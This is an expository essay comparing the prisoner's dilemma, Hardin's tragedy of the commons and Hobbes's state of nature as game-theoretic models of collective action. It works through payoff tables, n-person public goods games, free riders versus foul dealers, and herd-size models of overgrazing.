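# The prisoner's dilemma, the tragedy of the commons and Hobbes's state of nature as models of collective action

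## What do the three models describe?

The prisoner's dilemma, the tragedy of the commons and the state of nature are simplified models of collective action, in which a good result for a group depends on what each member chooses to do. The state of nature is the oldest. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described how people would live without a government. The prisoner's dilemma, which dates from 1950, is a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 paper by the biologist Garrett Hardin, introduced the most recent of the three models and describes herdsmen ruining a pasture that all of them may graze.

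Writers in philosophy, economics and political science use all three models to explain collective action problems. A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if everyone did something than if no one did, but conflicting interests threaten that outcome. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave car exhaust as an example in *The Commons Dilemma Game* (1973). If drivers can choose whether to buy an anti-pollution device, a driver who doesn't buy one saves its full price, and a single car makes no appreciable difference to the air. Every driver can reason this way, so nobody buys the device, although they would all prefer that everyone bought it than that no one did.

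### The state of nature

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by claiming that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others, but never by enough to make them safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in practical wisdom, and jokingly offers as proof that nearly everyone is content with his own share, which is usually a sign of an equal division.

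Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Someone who plants and builds can therefore expect others to join forces and take his crop, and perhaps his liberty or his life. Whoever takes the farm then faces the same danger from the next invader.

People who see this distrust one another, a state that Hobbes calls diffidence. He thinks the most reasonable protection is anticipation, his word for striking first out of fear of being struck. The anticipator masters as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until nobody has enough power left to endanger him. Some people, whom commentators call dominators, enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others, called moderates, would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds". But moderates cannot survive for long by defence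 alone while dominators grow stronger with each invasion. So the moderates attack too, and Hobbes holds that others ought to allow it, because the moderates' survival requires it.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people fight for gain, diffidence makes them fight for safety, and glory makes them fight for reputation, over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion.

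Hobbes argues that where no common power keeps people in awe, they are in a war of every man against every man. He uses "war" to mean a "known disposition" to fight, which lasts for as long as people have no assurance to the contrary, even when nobody is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. The expectation of violence alone causes much of the damage. Nobody farms, builds or ships goods by sea, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. Without those things there is no learning, art or society, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

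Hobbes offers doubtful readers evidence from everyday life. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests even inside his own house, though he lives under laws and public officers. Hobbes takes these precautions as signs that the man distrusts his fellow citizens, and even his own children and servants. He concedes that the whole world was never in such a war at one time. He points instead to parts of America, whose peoples he believed had no government beyond the family, to countries that have fallen into civil war, and to kings, who keep forts, guns and spies trained on one another at all times. He adds that the kings' subjects can still work and prosper, so this hostility does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

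In Hobbes's account, fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life incline people to leave the state of nature and make peace, and they can work out the terms by reason. Hobbes's second "law of nature" is that a man should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his right to do anything he likes to anyone. If the others will not give up theirs, he has no reason to give up his own, since he would only make himself their prey. If two people can each either keep that right or lay it down, there are four possible results. Three centuries later, game theorists drew up a table with four such cells, for quite different purposes.

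### The prisoner's dilemma

After the Second World War the Rand Corporation recruited mathematicians and other academics to study military strategy scientifically. Two of them, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, wanted to know how people would play games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss and the players can't make binding agreements. They also wanted to know whether real players would learn to reach the outcomes that the new theory of such games identified as stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded a couple of colleagues in early 1950 to play one such game a hundred times in a row. Flood described the work in a 1952 Rand report, and his *Some Experimental Games* (1958) presented six experiments and analyses of this kind to readers of a management journal.

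Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, added the story of the prisoners to make the game accessible to psychologists at Stanford. His unpublished handout of May 1950 was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", as the economist Eric Rasmusen (2005) learned from Tucker himself. The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. John Nash, who was Tucker's student, also included a game with this structure in his 1950 doctoral dissertation, as the second of six examples, but did not particularly emphasize it.

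The sentences in the story vary from one telling to the next. In the version of Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, two men have robbed a bank, but the police cannot convict either of them without a confession. They make each man the same offer:

- If he confesses and his partner does not, he goes free and the partner serves ten years.
- If both confess, each serves five years.
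- If neither confesses, each serves one year on a lesser charge.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If his partner confesses, confessing means five years instead of ten. If his partner stays silent, confessing means freedom instead of a year. So both confess and serve five years, when they could have served one by both staying silent.

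Game theorists strip away the bank and the police and call the two moves cooperating and defecting. To cooperate is to make the move that serves everyone if all make it, here staying silent. To defect is to make the move that serves the person who makes it, here confessing. In place of years in prison each outcome gets a payoff, a number that is higher the more the player prefers that outcome:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
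|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two players are Row and Column, and the first number in each cell is Row's payoff. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting alone (5). R is the reward for joint cooperation (3), P is the punishment for joint defection (1), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (0). A game of this form is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

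Two facts make the game a dilemma. First, defecting is a dominant move, meaning one that is better for a player whatever the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The game is symmetric, so defecting is dominant for Column too. Second, if both players defect, each gets 1, but each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. In general, T > R and P > S make defection dominant, and R > P makes joint defection worse for both players than joint cooperation.

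Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. A player who switches alone from joint defection drops from 1 to 0. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Joint defection is Pareto-inferior, meaning that another available outcome is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. It is the only Pareto-inferior outcome of the four, because moving from any of the others makes somebody worse off. Flood and Dresher cared about the game because they thought this result counted against the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

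Defecting is the better choice for Row whatever Column does, so Row needs no opinion about Column's character, intelligence or plans. The players need not be selfish either, because the payoffs rank outcomes by whatever each player cares about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who rationally pursue any goals can achieve less of them than if they had not pursued them rationally. An ordinary trade can have the same payoff order as the bank robbers' problem. In the same entry's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each may keep a cap or hand it over. If each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 3, then swapping gives each of them 3, keeping gives each 1, and a player who keeps one cap and receives the other has 4 while the giver has nothing.

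With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation. This matters when players meet more than once.

### The pasture

Hardin asks the reader to picture a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. This may work for centuries, because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry. Once society becomes stable, the numbers rise, and each herdsman asks what he would gain from one more animal. Because he keeps all the proceeds from selling it, the gain to him is nearly +1. The extra overgrazing hurts every herdsman, so his share of the harm is only "a fraction of -1". The sum is positive, so he adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman makes the same calculation, and together they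 ruin the pasture.

Taken literally, these figures do not quite produce a tragedy, because the owner's gain of 1 and the loss of 1 spread over the group cancel out. The harm has to be larger than the gain, as in an example from Dawes. Ten people each graze one 1,000-pound bull on a pasture that can sustain ten. When one of them adds an eleventh, every bull's weight falls to 900 pounds. The owner of two bulls now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the other nine have lost 100 pounds each, 900 in all. The total weight on the pasture has dropped from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

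Hardin found the pasture scenario in a little-known pamphlet of 1833, William Forster Lloyd's *Two lectures on the checks to population*, which Lloyd had delivered at Oxford the year before. Dawes calls the pasture "a somewhat minor point" in Lloyd and gives Hardin most of the credit for developing it. Hardin's essay, too, is mainly about population. He argued that parents in a welfare state do not bear the full cost of another child, because everyone born has a claim on the common stock. He attacked a United Nations statement of 1967 that left the size of a family to the family itself, and wrote that "freedom to breed" would ruin everyone. He thought appeals to conscience were useless because people who heed them have fewer children than people who do not, so conscience dies out over the generations. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as people already accept in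 taxes and parking fines. He thought private property would be enough for pastures and farmland.

Most later readers used Hardin's pasture example and set aside his population policy. This does not weaken the model, because the reasoning about cattle does not depend on his views about birth rates. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, find that few economists engaged with the essay in its first decade, and that those who did mostly used the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for something they already knew. Hardin also ignored the economists who had written on shared resources before him, such as H. Scott Gordon on fisheries in 1954.

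### How the three came together

Hardin's essay mentions game theory and uses noughts and crosses as an illustration, but it never refers to the prisoner's dilemma. Other writers linked the prisoner's dilemma to the commons and to Hobbes's state of nature. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler, 2009) cites three early examples for Hobbes: Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls called the state of nature the "classical example" of the prisoner's dilemma. *Hobbes and game theory revisited* (Eggers) describes Gauthier's study as pioneering.

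On this reading, to cooperate is to live peacefully and to defect is to attack. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) explain in *Unravelling into war* that attacking a peaceful neighbour brings gain and glory, while staying peaceful beside an aggressive one is a calamity. Each person therefore does better by attacking, whatever the neighbour does, and they all end up in a war that they like less than peace. Gauthier compared the situation to disarmament between states. The comparison suits all three models, since Hobbes described kings with guns on their frontiers and Hardin opened his essay with a passage on the nuclear arms race. Hobbes's moderates fit the reading less well, and commentators have continued to discuss this difficulty.

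Dawes linked the pasture to the game in 1973 and developed the link in a paper published in 1975. He turned the herdsmen's situation into a game with explicit rules. Everyone receives a basic payoff. A defector also receives an extra sum, like the proceeds of an additional animal, but each defection brings a penalty slightly larger than that sum, like the overgrazing, which all the players share equally. With two players, a basic payoff of 3, an extra sum of 5 and a penalty of 6 for each defection, two cooperators get 3 each. A lone defector gets 3 + 5 - 3 = 5, and the lone cooperator gets 3 - 3 = 0. Two defectors get 3 + 5 - 6 = 2 each. Since T > R > P > S, this small commons is a prisoner's dilemma, and only P differs from the matrix above.

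By 1980 the three models had become one topic. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes 1980), a review for psychologists, listed the ruler of *Leviathan* and Hardin's mutual coercion as two answers to the question of how to get people to cooperate. This assumes that a herdsman, a robber under questioning and a frightened man without a government face the same structure of choice, which may not be so. If they do, the dominance proof seems to leave each of them no reason to cooperate, however much they would all gain if everyone cooperated. That raises the question of whether cooperating can still be rational for an individual.

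## What structure do the three models share?

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, but Hardin's pasture has many herdsmen and Hobbes's state of nature includes everyone. Comparing the three models requires a version of the game for any number of players.

The simplest extension to many players keeps the four payoffs of the two-player game. Everyone gets R if all cooperate and P if all defect, and in every mixed case each cooperator gets S and each defector gets T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma, it is doubtful that many real situations look like this. Under these rules, one defector in a town of a thousand would hurt a cooperator exactly as much as 999 defectors would.

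In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* (1985), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines an n-person prisoner's dilemma using only the two conditions that make the two-player game a dilemma: defecting is dominant for each player, yet universal defection is Pareto-inferior to universal cooperation. The definition doesn't specify how much each additional cooperator or defector affects the payoffs, so it covers very different situations.

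### The public goods game

Economists and psychologists most often use the example of the public goods game. It is named after goods such as clean air and national defence, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them. Each of n players starts with a sum of money, E, and either cooperates by putting it into a common pot or defects by keeping it. The organiser multiplies the pot by a number m and divides it equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing.

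Suppose there are four players with 10 each, and the organiser doubles the pot. One player's 10 becomes 20, and each of the four players receives 5 of it. The giver has therefore paid 10 to get 5 back. A player's final holding depends on how many of the others give:

| Others who give | Player gives | Player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Keeping the money pays 5 more in every row, so it is the dominant move. If all four players therefore keep it, they end with 10 each instead of the 20 each they would have had if all had given. A lone defector gets 25 and a lone giver gets 5.

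The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma when m lies between 1 and n. Suppose that k of the other players give. A player who also gives receives (k + 1)mE/n, while a player who keeps the money has E + kmE/n. The difference is E - mE/n, whatever k is, so keeping is better for the individual exactly when m is less than n. If everyone gives, each player receives mE, and if nobody gives, each has E. Everyone is therefore better off when all give than when all keep exactly when m is more than 1.

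The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives different limits, m above 2 and below nE, but both are wrong. The lower limit comes from subtracting E from the payoff when everyone gives, but the players have already handed over their E, so mE is what they have at the end. A lower limit of 2 would also exclude the game in the table, which is clearly a dilemma. The upper limit is too high, because it would count a game with four players, 10 each and a multiplier of 6 as a dilemma, even though a player who gives 10 gets 15 back.

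Per Molander (1992), in *The Prevalence of Free Riding*, studied whether cooperation can arise spontaneously in games of this family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined the family by three conditions:

- The payoffs for cooperating and for defecting both rise with the number of cooperators.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating, however many others cooperate.
- The total payoff of all the players rises with each additional cooperator.

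The four-player game meets all of them. Both columns of the table rise by 5 with each additional giver, and keeping always yields 5 more than giving. The total rises by 10 with each gift, from 40 with no givers to 80 with four, because each gift takes 10 from one player and creates 20.

The condition about the total is stricter than a dilemma needs. The two-player game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meets it, because the total rises from 2 to 5 to 6 as the players switch to cooperating. If T were 8 instead of 5, defecting would still be dominant and joint defection would still be worse for both players than joint cooperation. But one defector and one cooperator would together get 8, more than the 6 that two cooperators get. That game meets Pettit's two conditions for a prisoner's dilemma but fails Molander's.

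### The pasture and the state of nature as n-person games

A herdsman on a shared pasture cooperates by holding back and defects by adding an animal. Suppose four herdsmen each earn 20 when all of them hold back. An extra animal earns its owner 10 but does 20 in damage to the grass, which costs each of the four 5. If one herdsman adds an animal, he earns 20 + 10 - 5 = 25 and the others earn 15. If all four do, each earns 20 + 10 - 20 = 10. A herdsman who holds back while the other three add animals earns 20 - 15 = 5.

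These numbers match those in the table. Leaving an animal off the pasture is the same move as putting 10 into the pot, since the herdsman gives up 10 and spares the group 20 in damage. This is Dawes's commons game with four players instead of two. The multiplier m is here the damage an animal does divided by its owner's gain. As before, the damage must be greater than the gain, but one herdsman's share of it must be smaller than the gain. Hardin's figures of +1 and -1 give a multiplier of exactly 1, which is just too low for a tragedy.

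Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), separates cases in which people pool money or effort to make something from cases in which they restrain themselves to prevent harm. He calls the second kind constraint cases, and the pasture is one of them. The economist Vilfredo Pareto described the logic of such cases in 1916, long before Hardin.

The fit depends on what counts as cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each herdsman a single cow and takes cooperating to mean keeping it off the pasture. It also assumes that a few cows do negligible harm and that a ruined pasture cannot get any worse. The better the grass, the more a herdsman gains by using it, while one who stays away gets almost nothing from it. So the incentive to defect grows as more of the others cooperate, whereas in the public goods game it stays at 5.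 The total payoff also peaks well before everybody cooperates, so an authority that pushed for full cooperation would leave good grass uneaten. The entry describes this as a mild prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is never worse than cooperating and is sometimes better, and universal cooperation still beats universal defection, but none of Molander's conditions holds.

It seems more natural to say that a herdsman cooperates by keeping to a share the land can bear than by keeping no animals, since Hardin's herdsman was deciding whether to add one more. But both versions assume that using the pasture more never leaves a herdsman worse off, which may not hold when the pasture is close to collapse.

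In the state of nature, cooperating means disarming and living peacefully, and defecting means staying armed and attacking. Cullity reads Hobbes as describing another constraint case, in which the shared good is civil peace. On Hobbes's account, universal peace is clearly better than universal war for everyone, or for nearly everyone if some people love conquest enough. It is less clear that attacking is dominant, since a moderate with peaceful neighbours might prefer to leave them in peace.

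Molander's condition about the total payoff is also doubtful here. If one man disarms while everyone else stays armed, and his neighbours kill him, his loss is probably greater than anything they gain, so the total falls. It would rise only once enough people had disarmed to protect one another or to make attacks rare. So even if attacking is dominant, the state of nature may be an n-person prisoner's dilemma in Pettit's sense without being one in Molander's.

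### Free riders and foul dealers

When one player in the four-player game keeps the money and the other three give, the three givers have 15 each. That is 5 less than if the defector had also given, and they may well resent it, but it is still more than the 10 they would have had if nobody had given. Pettit calls this kind of defector a free rider. His examples include a tug-of-war team member who doesn't pull and a visitor who drops litter in a park that others keep clean.

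Pettit contrasts free riding with the case of a community of armed and violent people who would all be better off if everyone destroyed their weapons at an agreed time. If everyone except one man does so, the others are at his mercy. Pettit calls this man a foul dealer. A foul dealer leaves the others worse off than if everyone had defected, in this case by staying armed, whereas a free rider leaves them worse off than if everyone had cooperated.

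Pettit distinguishes free riders from foul dealers by their reasons for defecting. A free rider holds back because his own contribution is very unlikely to determine whether the group gets the good. If he knew that the group needed exactly one more contribution, he would make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a vote. Twenty-five people support a proposal, nobody else has a vote, and it takes 13 votes to pass. A supporter who knows that exactly 12 others will vote does better by voting. In every other case his vote doesn't change the result, and a supporter who doesn't know the number may well stay at home. Because contributing is better when exactly one more contribution is needed, Pettit says that free rider problems meet the definition of a prisoner's dilemma only for practical purposes. A foul dealer, by contrast, would defect even if he knew that universal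 disarmament depended on him alone, because a gun is most useful when nobody else has one.

No single gift is decisive in the public goods game, since each one adds the same amount. A lone defector is a free rider only if the givers still end up with more than E, which is what they would have if nobody gave. He leaves each of them with (n - 1)mE/n, so the multiplier m must be greater than n/(n - 1). With four players that limit is 4/3. If the organiser multiplied the pot by 1.2 instead of 2, the three givers would have 9 each, less than if nobody had given. With a hundred players the limit is about 1.01, because one missing gift reduces each giver's payoff very little. A lone defector in a large group is therefore nearly always a free rider. This limit does not apply to an armed man among the disarmed, because he takes what others have instead of withholding something of his own.

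Every two-player prisoner's dilemma is a case of foul dealing, because the lone cooperator gets S, which is always less than P. The formula gives the same result, since a lone defector would be a free rider only if m were more than 2, but the game is a dilemma only if m is less than 2. In this respect the two-player game is closer to Hobbes's state of nature than to a pasture with many herdsmen.

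The contrast affects how the others can respond. The victims of a foul dealer do better by going back to defecting, so he has reason to believe their threat to do so. In the four-player game, the three givers would drop from 15 to 10 if they all stopped giving to punish the fourth player. Pettit concludes that free riders have little to fear from such threats. This matters when people face the same problem repeatedly, because the usual way to sustain cooperation is to threaten to withdraw it.

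Pettit also describes a weaker form of foul dealing, in which the lone defector leaves some of the others, but not all, worse off than if everyone had defected. Each cooperator would then have reason to retaliate only if his first priority were avoiding the worst possible result. This weaker form may better describe a large population without a government, since one armed man cannot rob everybody.

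### Does the size of the group matter?

David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily find out what the other intends and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners would find it hard to agree on so complicated a plan and harder still to carry it out. Each would also look for an excuse to avoid the trouble and expense, and "would lay the whole burden on others".

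Hume names two obstacles here, the difficulty of organizing a crowd and the temptation to shirk, and only the second relates to the prisoner's dilemma. The two neighbours do not face a prisoner's dilemma if the drained meadow is worth the work to each of them, because neither can get it without doing his part.

The economist Mancur Olson developed the point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which Cullity describes as the first book-length study of the free rider problem. Olson objected to social theories that predict a group's behavior by adding up its members' interests. A large group may share an interest and still do nothing about it, because each member would rather leave the work to others. He argued that in a democracy small, tightly knit minorities therefore tend to prevail over larger, looser majorities. Organizations can overcome this problem by offering a private benefit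 only to members, as a trade union does when it offers them cheaper insurance.

The public goods game seems to support Olson because it holds m fixed as more people share the pot, so each player gets a smaller share of every gift. A player who gives E has a net cost of E - mE/n. With 10 each and a doubled pot, that is 5 in a group of four, 8 in a group of ten and 9.80 in a group of a hundred. Holding m fixed is reasonable for money or fish but wrong for a lighthouse, because one ship's use of the light leaves no less of it for the others. If a gift of 10 were worth 5 to every member whatever the group's size, giving would cost a net 5 in a group of four and in a group of four thousand.

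According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and Brooks argue that in realistic cases the incentive to defect rises with the number of cooperators rather than the number of players, because each addition to a public good is usually worth less than the one before. Suppose that giving costs 10, and that the first gift is worth 8 to each of four players, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. A player would lose 2 by giving alone and 7 by giving when all three others do. Defecting is still dominant, and all four still prefer universal giving, which leaves each of them 11 better off. But a government that relied on rewards or fines would need much larger ones to get the last player to give than the first.

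If the first gift were worth 12 instead of 8, a player who expected nobody else to give would gain 2 by giving, and defecting would no longer be dominant. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reaches the same conclusion mathematically for public goods games in which returns diminish or increase with the number of givers. In Cullity's example, someone whose town has a police force that millions of people pay for may prefer not to pay, but might find it worthwhile to join a local vigilante group if there were no police.

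Brennan and Brooks are probably right that size alone need not change the payoffs, but this does not refute Hume and Olson. In a larger group, each person is less likely to be decisive, others are less likely to notice a defection, and it is harder to single out and punish the defector. Molander's results also support Hume and Olson. He studied populations in which successful strategies spread, including strategies that cooperate only if others do. Two-player games were more favourable to cooperation than games with three or more players, and the difference was qualitative. He concluded that spontaneous cooperation in larger groups was less likely than much of the recent literature had suggested.

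### Where the models belong among collective action problems

Cullity's classification starts with collective action problems and then narrows. He distinguishes these from coordination problems, in which people fail to get what they all want only because they lack information. For example, two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral might go to different churches even though their interests don't conflict.

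A free rider problem, in his sense, is a collective action problem in which each person's incentive not to contribute threatens the efficient production of some good. The game of chicken, in which each player prefers to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, is a collective action problem but not a free rider problem. Many free rider problems have the structure of an n-person prisoner's dilemma, but in others, such as the example of the police, defecting isn't dominant. Cullity's definition of the n-person dilemma also includes a ranking that Pettit leaves out, in which each player most prefers to be the only defector and least prefers to be the only cooperator. The payoffs of 25 and 5 in the four-player game satisfy this ranking.

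The tragedy of the commons is the narrowest category. Cullity defines it as an n-person prisoner's dilemma in which everyone has free access to a resource and unrestricted use exhausts it. It counts as a free rider problem even if every herdsman overgrazes, so that no one is free riding on anyone else's restraint.

Cullity also counts Hobbes's problem of peace as a free rider problem, while Pettit would call an armed man among the disarmed a foul dealer. Cullity asks whether people have an incentive not to contribute to a shared good, and Pettit asks how badly off a lone defector leaves everyone else, so the same man can be both a free rider and a foul dealer.

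The classification also depends on who the players are. Cullity counts climate change as a free rider problem among nations, but not among individuals. Every nation will eventually be worse off than if all of them had cut their emissions. But most of the harm from the emissions of people who are now old and rich will fall on people who are young or not yet born, so the emitters would not have been better off if everyone in their generation had held back. He thinks this is worse than a collective action problem. The same would be true of a pasture that lasted the herdsmen's lifetimes but failed their grandchildren. Hardin's story is a prisoner's dilemma only if the herdsmen who add animals live to see the grass run out, and only if adding an animal benefits its owner whatever the others do.

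## Is an overused commons a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether a herder gains by adding an animal depends partly on how many are already on the pasture. Dawes's version of the commons leaves this out. In it, each extra animal does the same damage however many there are, and a herder decides only whether to add one. Real herders choose the size of their herds, and their animals are worth less as the grass gets thinner. In a model with both features, the herders still overgraze, but they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

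### A pasture with five herders

Suppose five herders share a pasture for a season, and each animal is worth 120 minus the total number of animals grazing there. A single animal would be worth 119, sixty would be worth 60 each, and 120 would be worth nothing. Economics courses often use models of this form. *Strategic Behavior* (2022), a university problem set, includes one about two farmers who keep goats.

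A herder's income is the number of his animals times the value of each. If the other four have 80 animals between them and he keeps g, each animal is worth 40 - g, so he earns g × (40 - g). When two numbers add up to 40, their product is largest if both are 20, so he does best with 20 animals. In general, his best herd is half the difference between 120 and the number of animals the others keep.

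If all five keep 20 animals, each herd is therefore the best reply to the other four, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The pasture then holds 100 animals worth 20 each, and every herder earns 400. Together, the herders would earn the most with 60 animals worth 60 each. Each would then keep 12 animals and earn 720.

The joint plan is not stable, because if the other four herders keep 12 animals each, the fifth does best with 36, which would earn him 1,296. If the others keep 20 each, his best herd is 20, and if they have 120 animals in total, he should keep none. Each herder's best herd size depends on what the others do, so the herders have no dominant move. *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi, 2021) reports that Romagny and colleagues reached the same conclusion for two players who can choose from a continuous range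 of moves.

The herds also stop growing. At the equilibrium, a herder who adds a 21st animal gets 19 for it but loses 1 on each of his other 20, so he is worse off by 1. Hardin's herdsman always adds another animal because he always compares a gain of nearly +1 with a fraction of -1. Here the gain shrinks as the pasture fills, and the herder's own share of the damage grows with his herd. Hardin was right that the herder ignores the harm to others, which is 80 for the 21st animal, and this is why the pasture has 100 animals instead of 60. But it doesn't follow that each man must increase his herd "without limit".

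The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote of Hardin's passage on the commons that it would be hard to find another as short and famous with as many errors. Diekert (2012) quotes this remark in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective* and largely agrees, but shows that other models can produce the complete loss of profit that Hardin described.

### When the choice is between two herd sizes

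The prisoner's dilemma comes back if each herder can choose only between 12 animals, his share of the joint plan, and 20, his herd at the equilibrium:

| Other herders who keep 20 | He keeps 12 | He keeps 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 1,040 |
| 1 | 624 | 880 |
| 2 | 528 | 720 |
| 3 | 432 | 560 |
| 4 | 336 | 400 |

Keeping 20 now gives a higher payoff in every row, so it is dominant. T is 1,040, R is 720, P is 400 and S is 336, the order a prisoner's dilemma requires. A lone defector is a free rider in Pettit's sense, because the four cooperators still get 624 each, well above the 400 they would get if everyone defected.

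The political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, describes a similar game with two herders and two moves, which she calls the Hardin herder game. If the meadow can feed L animals well, a herder cooperates by grazing L/2 and defects by grazing as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. Two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn nothing, while a lone defector earns 11 and the other herder loses 1.

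The result depends heavily on which two herd sizes the herders can choose. If the choice is between 12 and 25 animals, a herder does better with 25 when up to two of the others keep 25. When three others keep 25, though, a herder earns 252 with 12 animals and only 200 with 25. This is a game of chicken, in which three herders end up keeping 25 animals and earning 525 each, while two keep 12 and earn 252 each. Only the available herd sizes have changed, so it is misleading to ask whether the pasture itself is a prisoner's dilemma.

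Diekert disagrees with Carrozzo Magli and colleagues about Hardin's own story. Diekert sets one herdsman against "all others" in a two-by-two table. If everyone keeps a single cow, each earns 1. A herdsman who alone adds a second cow earns 2 minus a small cost, and everyone else loses the same small amount. If everybody adds a cow, nobody earns anything. A herdsman who expects the others to add cows does better by holding back, so universal overgrazing is not an equilibrium.

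Carrozzo Magli and colleagues object that in this table one man's cow affects him as much as everyone else's cows combined. They assume instead that every extra cow does the same damage, which gives a true prisoner's dilemma. They are right about Diekert's table, but their version is the same game as Dawes's, which also assumes that damage never speeds up. They accept that the game could become chicken if a few more cows could make the pasture collapse suddenly.

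### More herders and more seasons

With n herders free to choose any herd size, each keeps 120/(n + 1) animals at the equilibrium. The loss from acting separately grows quickly with the number of herders:

| Herders | Animals on the pasture | Each earns | Each would earn under the joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 720 |
| 59 | 118 | 4 | 61 |

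A sole owner loses nothing to overgrazing, and two herders lose only a ninth of what they could earn. The 59 herders keep only two animals each, yet together they destroy more than nine tenths of the pasture's value, so Hardin's word "ruin" is nearly accurate for a large group.

This model covers a single season, whereas real overgrazing also reduces the grass that grows back. Diekert describes a standard fishing model in which the stock regrows each year. Two equally efficient fishers are enough to remove all the profit, because each gains by taking fish that the other has spared. If one has lower costs, that fisher reduces the stock until the other can no longer make money, and keeps it there to stop the rival returning. Some profit then remains, but less than under the best joint plan. Damage that lasts from year to year can therefore make even a small group do badly.

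### What if cooperating means staying away?

A herder who cooperates in the five-herder model still uses the pasture but grazes a smaller herd. In *The tragedy of the commons as a voting game*, Bovens (2015) instead considers herders who have one animal each and either send it to the commons or feed it in a barn. The standard n-person prisoner's dilemma assumes that overgrazing also lowers the payoff of those who stay away. Bovens finds it more natural to assume that barn feeding gives a fixed payoff. The result then depends on how that payoff compares with what herders get when all of them use the commons.

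Suppose there are ten herders, and an animal on the commons is worth 30 minus twice the number grazing there. A lone animal is worth 28, and if ten animals graze, each is worth 10.

- If barn feeding pays 8, everyone grazes and gets 10. No other outcome is better for all of them, because anyone who switched to the barn would drop to 8. This is not a prisoner's dilemma.
- If barn feeding pays exactly 10, universal grazing is still an equilibrium. When some herders switch to the barn, they lose nothing and the others gain. Bovens calls this a degenerate prisoner's dilemma.
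- If barn feeding pays 15, universal grazing is not an equilibrium, because a herder who gets 10 would rather use the barn. Seven herders graze and get 16 each, and three use their barns and get 15. An eighth grazing animal would be worth only 14. This is a game of chicken.

Bovens concludes that with a fixed barn payoff, Hardin's story is never a true prisoner's dilemma. He thinks littering is a better example. Each person prefers dropping an empty can to carrying it home, however many others litter, and the litter makes the town less pleasant for everyone, including those who don't litter.

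His argument is correct for herders who can leave the pasture and escape the damage. It doesn't apply to a herder who cuts his herd from 20 to 12, since his remaining animals eat the same thin grass as everyone else's. Overuse is also possible without a prisoner's dilemma. If barn feeding yields 8 per herder, the herders would get 140 in total if five of them used barns, instead of 100 when all of them graze. The grazers would get 20 each and could pay 6 to each barn user, leaving everyone with 14.

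Leaving a commons unused can be worse than overusing it. When barn feeding pays 15, ten barn feeders earn 150 in total, compared with 157 in the chicken equilibrium, where seven animals graze, and 178 under the best plan, where four graze.

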